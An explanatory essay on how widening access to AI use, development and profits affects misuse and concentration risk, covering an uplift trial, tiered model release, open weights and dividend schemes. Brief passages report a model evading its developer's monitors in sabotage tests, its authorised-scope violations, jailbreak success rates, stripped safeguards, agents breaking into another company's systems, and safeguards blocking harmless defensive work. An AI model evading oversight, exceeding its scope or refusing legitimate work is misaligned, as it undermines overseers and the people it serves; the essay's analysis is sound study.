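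People don't always need much equipment to use AI. Speakers at an international workshop on unequal access to compute mentioned AI tools that people in areas with poor connections can use through WhatsApp (summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*).

AI can also make people more productive, which can raise some people's incomes. But Seger and colleagues point out that companies usually charge for their more powerful tools, so these gains go disproportionately to people who can already afford them.

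Wide use also helps reveal a model's faults. Seger and colleagues suggest finding these faults through staged release, in which developers publish increasingly powerful versions of a model and study how people use each one before publishing the next. The pauses also give other institutions time to strengthen vulnerable systems. This works well when early failures are small, such as a wave of fake invoices that a bank can learn from. It is less suited to risks like an engineered epidemic, because even the first one would be a catastrophe.

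### How wider use could increase harm

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, discusses the "access effect": as a capability becomes cheaper, more people can reach it, and it becomes more likely that some of them are malicious. A simple formula shows what determines the resulting harm:

added harm ≈ *N* × *m* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*

Here *N* is the number of people who gain access, *m* is the proportion of them who are malicious, *p*₁ is a malicious person's chance of success with AI, *p*₀ is that chance without AI, and *S* is the harm that one success causes.

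Suppose 100 million people gain access to a model, and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to cause mass death. If the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.1. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, wider access adds 1,000 expected deaths. For a scam that costs its victim $500, an extra 0.1 successes would add only $50 of expected harm. But scammers are far more common than would-be mass murderers, and cheaper inference lets each of them make many more attempts.

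The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the true value of *m*. New users may also differ from existing ones. A well-funded criminal group can already afford the best models, so a price cut mainly adds attackers with less money, who may have less skill. The formula also leaves out defenders. If wider use helps them find weaknesses first, every attacker's chance of success could fall. The difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ is the easiest term for researchers to test.

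### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group (76 people) could use the internet but not AI. The other (77 people) could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous requests.

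The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

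Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show manual techniques that are hard to put into words.

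Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all five tasks, including two that were not part of the main outcome. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. In the invented example above, a ratio of 1.42 would add about 420 expected deaths and 2.62 would add 1,620, while 0.74 would reduce the total. Even this range is too narrow, because the trial measured separate laboratory tasks and not a complete attack.

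The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the chatbots gave no dangerous help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result could overstate the danger, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It could also understate the danger, because the models are now more than a year old and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The trial also included no trained biologists, who would be better at recognising a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

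### The tiered release of GPT-6 Astra

Manual skill is much less of an obstacle in cybersecurity, because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety rules. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI designed and ran much of this testing itself, but it had a commercial reason to avoid the "Critical" label, which required stronger safeguards and delayed the release.

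OpenAI released the model widely anyway, but with different permissions for different users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, received it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Free users were not on the list. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use Astra to check code for security problems but not to create exploits. OpenAI gave access for advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

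In the formula, OpenAI let *N* grow for most of Astra's capabilities but kept it very small for the most dangerous ones. Vetting is also meant to lower *m*. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an earlier version of the scheme that required users to verify their identity and unlocked more powerful features at higher levels of verification.

### What a provider can and cannot stop

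This arrangement depends on hosted access, which lets a provider answer a hospital's security team while refusing an anonymous subscriber who sends an identical request. The provider can also tighten the rules after release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, uses separate classifiers to catch some that the model would otherwise answer, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

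These safeguards still let some requests through. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards might block the answer or flag the account. But some harmful requests look innocent. A fraudulent email can read like a genuine one from a bank, and an attacker can split a suspicious project into ordinary-looking pieces.

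A model can also cause harm when its user doesn't intend any. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to exceed its authorised scope, but its written reasoning has become harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever outside customers have it use tools, which the company says takes significant compute. Some of that compute could otherwise have served more users.

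Safeguards also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including defensive security work. Some security researchers complain that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA reported their complaint in *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, a November 2026 article on a later model. Hosted safeguards do have this weakness, because they protect the public only from capabilities that attackers cannot get elsewhere. This doesn't mean OpenAI should remove them, since Astra may be considerably more capable than the alternatives.

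Users of hosted AI depend on the provider's judgement and commercial decisions. OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender while also selling to defenders, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards these sales as a critical source of revenue. A small clinic that relies on a hosted model has little recourse if the provider raises the price, lowers usage limits or mistakes the clinic's work for an attack. Monitoring also lets the provider see what millions of people ask. Wider use of hosted AI can therefore reduce misuse risk compared with unmonitored use while increasing concentration risk.

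### Benefits without direct access

Restricting a dangerous tool deprives the public of little if most of its benefits come from what a few skilled people produce with it. Seger and colleagues discuss a drug-discovery system that could also find toxins. If 5,000 pharmaceutical researchers could make good use of it, opening it to 50 million people would probably produce few additional medicines, because most of them could not test or manufacture a drug. But if one person in a million were malicious, 50 malicious people would gain access, whereas the 5,000 researchers would probably include none. The researchers would still need supervision, since a malicious chemist is more likely to succeed than a malicious amateur. Seger and colleagues suggest that the public might choose to license specific people to use such a system on everyone's behalf.

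Benefits have spread in this way in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. MikroTik then released fixes, so router owners can protect themselves without using the models. The EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes for all four are now public. OpenAI has an interest in publicising such successes, but outsiders can examine the published fixes.

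This approach doesn't work for tutoring or help with a personal letter, because people have to use the system themselves to benefit. Even for drug discovery, whether it works depends on what the licensed users do with their results. If they patented the new medicines and charged more than most patients could pay, the public would get little benefit from a system it couldn't use.

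## What happens to risk when more people can build and modify AI?

The effect on risk depends on which part of AI development becomes more open. If more people study models for faults, AI will usually become safer. If more people can modify powerful open-weight models, the risk of misuse grows, because nobody can recall the weights or make later users keep the developer's safeguards. Training a frontier model from scratch has hardly become more open, since few organisations have enough compute.

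### Training, fine-tuning and studying models

Training a frontier model takes by far the most compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, though it rates this figure as speculative. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 76 days to do that much computation, even at full efficiency. The developer also needs a vast amount of data and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. It doesn't need access to anyone else's weights, because it produces its own.

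Fine-tuning can take very little compute. Training uses about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because the software must also calculate how to adjust each weight:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model with 10 billion weights on 1,000 sample letters of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a billionth of the estimate for GPT-5. One chip could do it in a minute at full speed, although real jobs run more slowly and usually go through the examples several times. The hospital needs either the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. It also needs someone who can prepare good examples and check the results, but that person doesn't have to be a programmer. Seger and colleagues list tools from Microsoft, Google, H2O and Amazon for building models without writing code.

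The access and resources needed to study a model depend on the question. A nurse with hosted access can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, with no programming and almost no compute. A researcher who wants to know what happens inside the model when it gives that advice needs the weights. To find out whether a particular training method caused the fault, researchers may have to train several models that differ only in that method. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from computer vision. Researchers initially credited the success of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to its training objective, but later controlled experiments showed that the objective had contributed less than they thought.

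| Activity | Compute | Skill | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of connected chips for weeks or months | A large team of specialists | None needed; the developer creates the weights |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | From one chip for minutes to a large server for days | Knowledge of the task, and some technical skill or a ready-made tool | Needed, unless a provider does the fine-tuning |
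| Studying models | From almost none to many chips for repeated training | Knowledge of the subject for simple tests, AI expertise for the rest | Needed to examine a model's internal workings |

### Faster progress, neglected needs and outside scrutiny

Seger and colleagues identify three goals of democratizing AI development and raise an objection to each. The first goal is faster progress. They object that as AI becomes more capable, misuse or loss of control could do more harm, and lawmakers and safety researchers may not keep up. This objection barely applies to a hospital adapting a model to write letters, because that doesn't make the most advanced AI more capable. It applies more strongly to spreading new methods for training more powerful models, which careless developers could use too.

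The second goal is to make products for people whom large companies neglect, such as speakers of a language with too few customers to be profitable. But Seger and colleagues warn that openly sharing a model also lets malicious people modify it, and that controls on how they use it are hard to enforce. How serious this is depends on the model. A small translation model would be of little use to an attacker, so its benefits probably outweigh its risks. If a project needs one of the most capable models, the conflict between serving neglected groups and preventing misuse is harder to avoid.

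The third goal is outside scrutiny. It assumes that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws, but the access they need could also help someone misuse it. Developers can reduce this conflict by giving vetted researchers more access than the public. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, lists researcher access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, with such programmes the company chooses who may examine its product, and critics have no right to take part.

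For outside scrutiny to reduce risk, someone must also fix the flaws it reveals. The provider of a hosted model can do this for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it.

### The gap in compute between companies and universities

In a TechRadar opinion article, *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*, Zhang (2026) complains that AI models have become easy to use but almost impossible to make. Researchers had similar worries before ChatGPT existed. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) investigated whether the growing need for compute had pushed universities out of AI research.

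Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. Their method relies on a surprise in 2012, when the winners of the ImageNet image-recognition contest showed how well neural networks performed when trained on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips, designed mainly for video games, soon became standard in AI research. The change barely affected other fields of computer science, so the researchers used conferences in those fields to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without it, an approach known as synthetic control.

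By one set of estimates, the world's largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published 5 fewer.

This is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Ahmed and Wahed didn't measure any institution's compute. They inferred its role partly from the wording of papers, which showed that large companies published more on deep learning, which trains large neural networks and needs a lot of compute. Companies also had more data and could pay higher salaries. The paper cites a count of 180 professors that large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Its estimates may also be too large if researchers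 moved into AI from other fields, because that would have reduced publication at the conferences used for comparison.

Companies now train most notable models. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories produced around 65% of the models covered by *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Allen and Taufer report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

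The gap in hardware has been growing too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, compared with 1.9-fold for those that governments and universities own and fund. At those rates, the companies' advantage grows almost sixfold in five years. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at more than 50 leading American institutions and found that the capacity of university systems grew about 18% a year, compared with 78% in industry.

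A university's total computing capacity doesn't show how much one researcher can use. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the 229 language-technology researchers who answered the question about GPU access had access to fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen respondents had access to about 86% of the GPUs in the survey.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting compute. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% did pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and their models had fewer than a billion weights. These percentages are rough because the team recruited a small sample through social media and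 personal contacts. Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in November 2026, although hardware has changed since 2024.

Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long pre-training would take on such hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, would take 41 days on four A100 GPUs, a data-centre chip popular with academics, or 18 days with more efficient software settings. Small-scale research is therefore more feasible than many academics assume. But the same four GPUs would need about 150 years at full speed to match the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5.

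Universities also differ greatly in how much computing power they have. Khandelwal and colleagues heard from a professor at an American liberal arts college that had no shared cluster, only four GPUs in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100 GPUs. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI noted that Princeton's purchase of 300 H100s made it one of the best-equipped universities in the world. The same week, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users.

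### Is compute what holds researchers back?

Two surveys suggest that compute isn't the main obstacle for most researchers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued, and they rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. *Resource Democratization* reports similar answers from over 500 researchers, with few differences between academia and industry. The surveys are so alike that they may not be independent evidence.

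These answers are compatible with a large gap in compute. Researchers choose questions they can answer with the equipment they have, so someone who gave up on training large models years ago may no longer think of compute as the obstacle. Most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed said they would run more expensive experiments if they could. Still, the surveys give good reason to doubt that chips alone would bring many more people into AI development. Allen and Taufer add that researchers at less wealthy universities also lack time and administrative support. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems that were also open to others.

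The gap matters for safety because some faults may appear only in large models. If academics can train only small ones, they can't independently test how a frontier developer's training methods produce such faults. They can examine finished open-weight models, but the public would have to rely on the companies for much of the evidence about how training shapes the behavior of the most powerful systems.

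The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, according to an estimate Kembery cites. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in five years, which some universities and criminal groups could afford. Kembery therefore warns that governments will miss dangerous models if they monitor only those that take a lot of compute to train, although he accepts that the fall in costs could slow.

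### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it, pass it on and run it on a private computer. If the developer later discovers that the model can help with a serious crime, it can stop distributing the weights but cannot delete existing copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting misuse risk as persistent and irreversible.

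The developer's safeguards don't bind later users either. The monitoring, blocking and account bans that protect a hosted model depend on control of the computers that run it. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. In AISI's tests of two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards barely hindered the testers. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 similarly helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber operations without resistance.

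A developer can also lose control of weights that it never meant to publish. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA only with academics and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues report that a week later the weights had leaked onto a file-sharing network, where anyone could get them. LLaMA was far less capable than current models, so the leak is better evidence of how hard weights are to control than of how much harm their release causes.

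Withholding the details of a technology may not work for long. In another case Seger and colleagues describe, Google researchers published a method for imitating artistic styles but kept the code private because of the risk of misuse. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the method using Stable Diffusion and shared it openly.

Some benefits of open weights depend on the same lack of control. AISI points out that users can run these models without sending data to a provider. A hospital, for example, could analyse patient records without sharing them with an outside company. AISI adds that no provider can change or withdraw a model that users rely on, and that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

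A developer can delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights by releasing the model in stages. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-October 2026, Epoch AI ranked it the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities. The delay gave those partners time to look for weaknesses before others could use the model, but a developer loses this control once the weights are public.

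### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones, which people can use only through their providers, by four months on average. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A lag of four months gives society much less time to prepare for each new capability than a lag of years would.

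Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day, found the most recent date when the leading model had not been significantly better, and counted the days since then. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag would be six months if the open model's central estimate had to be higher.

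The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen, and leading companies don't always release their best models. But the estimates for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 show that others can catch up quickly with much less compute. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier.

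AISI tested cyber skills separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

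Newer evidence doesn't clearly continue this trend. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. A lag measured in months can also hide large differences in ability. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its lag estimate doesn't predict when an open model will match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber tasks.

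### What defenders can do in a few months

The lag gives defenders a limited time to act. Suppose a new closed model can find a type of flaw in hospital software that earlier models missed. An open model with the same ability could follow four to seven months later. If the software company finds the flaw, writes a fix and gets hospitals to install it within three months, those hospitals will be protected before then. But a hospital that has to replace old equipment and needs a year to pay for it would still be vulnerable when the open model is released.

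This assumes that defenders can use the closed model during those months. A small hospital without access depends on its suppliers to find the flaws. It also assumes that the provider's safeguards, which are imperfect, keep attackers from using the same model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

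Even publishing a security fix can help attackers if the fix takes time to reach users. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies would therefore benefit from shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

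Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Delangue's argument is more persuasive for large technology companies that can update their systems quickly than for hospitals or local governments.

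These estimates don't apply directly to biological weapons, since AISI tested only cyber capabilities. A few months would also help less there, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than updating a browser.

### The marginal-risk standard

Supporters of open weights, whose regulation became a political dispute in 2026, often reply that a model's ability to help with a crime isn't enough reason to withhold it. Search engines, textbooks and existing AI models can help criminals too. What matters on this view is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

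marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, 5% with the best existing open-weight model and 5.5% with a new one. The new model adds 3.5 percentage points compared with no AI, but only half a point compared with the existing model. The decision whether to release it should be based on the half-point increase, because the existing model would still be available if the new one were withheld.

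To meet this standard, researchers would have to specify a threat and measure how well people could carry it out with the best tools they already have. They would then test similar people with the new model, without its safeguards, because users could remove them after release. They would also need to estimate how much the model helps defenders. Someone who claims that the marginal risk is negligible needs this evidence as much as someone who claims that it is large.

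Only parts of this evidence exist for recent models. In biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues had the right basic design, but it tested mid-2025 models and had no group that used an older open-weight model. Such a comparison would also need many more participants than that trial's 153. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 7.5%.

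For cyberattacks, there are more recent tests but few direct measurements of added harm. The joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks, though still far behind the leading American models. Its release therefore extended what people could do with open weights. But these tests compare models with one another, while marginal risk depends on how much more attackers can achieve with a model than without it. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, who might stop an attack in practice.

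Real attacks are also hard to interpret. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers find such tools useful. To estimate the added harm, investigators would have to know whether the same group could have carried out the attack with other tools, and how much longer it would have taken.

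The marginal-risk standard can also miss harm that builds up gradually, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If each of ten releases makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed, each increase looks small, but together they make success 2.6 times as likely. A developer or regulator could catch the cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

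When the evidence is this incomplete, the decision depends partly on which mistake would be easier to correct. A developer can still publish the weights after waiting three months for better tests, but cannot take them back once they are published. That favours waiting when a model might greatly increase the chance of a catastrophe. Waiting also has drawbacks, especially for researchers who need the weights and defenders who cannot get access to a closed model. For a small model no more capable than those already available, a long delay would hold these groups back while preventing little harm.

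## What happens to risk when AI profits are shared more widely?

Sharing AI's profits probably adds little to misuse risk, because a dividend doesn't give anyone access to a dangerous model. By itself, it also doesn't change who controls AI. The effects on governments and companies are harder to judge. Some indirect evidence suggests that a government that depends on AI revenue may regulate AI less strictly. A company that must give away part of its gains may have less reason to race its rivals, but this is conjecture.

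### Taxes, shares, pledges and payments for data

Governments can tax AI companies' profits or their shareholders' gains and pay out the revenue in cash, either to displaced workers or to everyone as a universal basic income. A tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes a loss. Governments can also hold shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The fund gains or loses as the shares rise or fall in value, even before the companies earn a profit.

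Company pledges to share future AI profits don't need a majority in parliament and can benefit people in any country, but they are voluntary. Seger and colleagues warn that philanthropy is inconsistent and can worsen inequality if badly managed.

Seger and colleagues also discuss paying the people whose writing, art, music and code are used to train AI models. A developer could license a dataset and pay everyone who contributed to it. But the developer may earn money from the model for years after training, and they leave open whether contributors should then receive more. Individual payments could also be tiny. If a developer paid $1 billion for the work of 100 million people, they would get $10 each on average, and large publishers would get far more than occasional bloggers. Small developers might be unable to afford licences, which would strengthen the largest companies.

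*Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the American senator's broader argument that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth must benefit humanity. Paying everyone equally avoids tracing each answer back to its sources. But a novelist whose books a model can imitate would get no more than someone who has never published anything, and Sanders's plan would pay only Americans.

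### American proposals for a public stake

In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals for sharing AI's gains in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that they include higher taxes on capital gains and lower taxes on wages, and quotes OpenAI's suggestions of "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and "taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI. According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would provide part of the starting money and the fund would pay returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left the size of these contributions for companies and policymakers to work out.

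In July, Ekonomist's *Sam Altman’ın Washington hamlesi*, a Turkish article based on a Financial Times report, said that Altman had raised the idea of giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. OpenAI would donate the shares, and the fund could pay dividends as Alaska does from its oil revenue. OpenAI wants other leading developers to contribute, but Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа* reports that it is unclear whether they would. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need approval from Congress.

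In June, Sanders introduced a much more far-reaching bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over half its stock. According to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), a commission of seven people would run the fund and could vote its shares to block harmful decisions by the companies. The president would choose the commissioners, subject to the Senate's approval. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the bill has virtually no chance of passing. The article also mentions Senator Elizabeth Warren's separate proposal for a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs to AI.

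Sanders estimates that his fund would hold nearly $7 trillion, and he promises an annual dividend of 5%. That would be about $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. OpenAI and Anthropic are valued at $852 billion and $965 billion, so half of both companies would contribute only about $900 billion to the fund. Most of the money would have to come from larger technology companies that also have other businesses. By comparison, a 5% payout on OpenAI's proposed donation would give each American about $6 a year.

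Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. Taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but if share prices halved, the dividend would halve too, and people who relied on it would lose income.

### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written before the current boom, sets out a more detailed plan for a voluntary commitment. AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of any extraordinarily large future profits. The amount would depend on a company's annual profits before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Profits of at least 1% of gross world product would count as a windfall, but small payments would start at 0.1%, partly so that a company couldn't easily argue later that it never meant the contract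 to bind it.

The schedule below comes from their report. The dollar amounts assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round figure for today's economy.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Equivalent in dollars | Share of profits in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1%–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1%–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
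| 10%–100% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe:

(0% × 0.1) + (1% × 0.9) + (20% × 1) = 0.209% of gross world product

In today's economy, the company would make $2.4 trillion in profit and donate about $251 billion, or about a tenth. Divided equally among the world's population, the donation would be about $30 per person. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the rates as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

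Companies might agree to this because an unlikely and distant payment costs little today. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the present cost at $649 million. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

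The cost of signing rises steeply as success becomes more likely. If the same company had a 20% chance of such profits and payments would start in ten years, signing would cost it about $410 billion by the usual method. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want companies to sign early.

The money would go to a "distributor", the other party to the contract, which could fund charities, build infrastructure, or pass money to governments or individuals. O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle who would run it. They suggest electing some of its decision-makers and letting individuals challenge its spending in court. But they also suggest giving the companies some influence over it, to make them willing to sign. How the public should decide on the shares is a matter of governance.

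### What the Clause would yield now

OpenAI would owe nothing under the Clause at its latest reported earnings. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* puts the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion and its operating margin at minus 122%. These unaudited figures imply an operating loss of about $7 billion for the quarter. Revenue has grown quickly since then. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a figure that is also unaudited. Even if all of that were profit, it would be 0.06% of gross world product, too little for the Clause to require any payment.

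The Clause might yield nothing even if OpenAI became very profitable. According to Asianet Newsable, the company would need $95 billion to $105 billion in annual free cash flow by 2030 to justify its $852 billion valuation. Free cash flow differs from profit, but a pre-tax profit of that size would be below the $120 billion threshold.

A larger company could reach the threshold sooner, because the Clause counts all its profits, including those from advertising or chips. With $200 billion in pre-tax profits, it would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the threshold, or $800 million. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause for the case where one company earns more than any company in history. If AI companies instead compete away their profits, the Clause does nothing for a translator who loses work to AI.

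A levy on revenue would raise money immediately. With a 1% levy on revenue of $70 billion, OpenAI would pay $700 million a year. But if the company were still making a loss, the money would come from its investors or customers, and the levy would not share any profits.

Companies can also change voluntary promises before paying anything out. As a precedent for the Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's former "capped-profit" structure, which limited its earliest investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In a May 2025 letter to staff, Altman announced that OpenAI would replace this structure with ordinary shares. A binding contract with an outside distributor would be harder to abandon than a company's own rules.

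### Universal basic compute

Altman has also floated the idea of giving people compute instead of money, though not as a worked-out plan. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the compute of a future model, which he called GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

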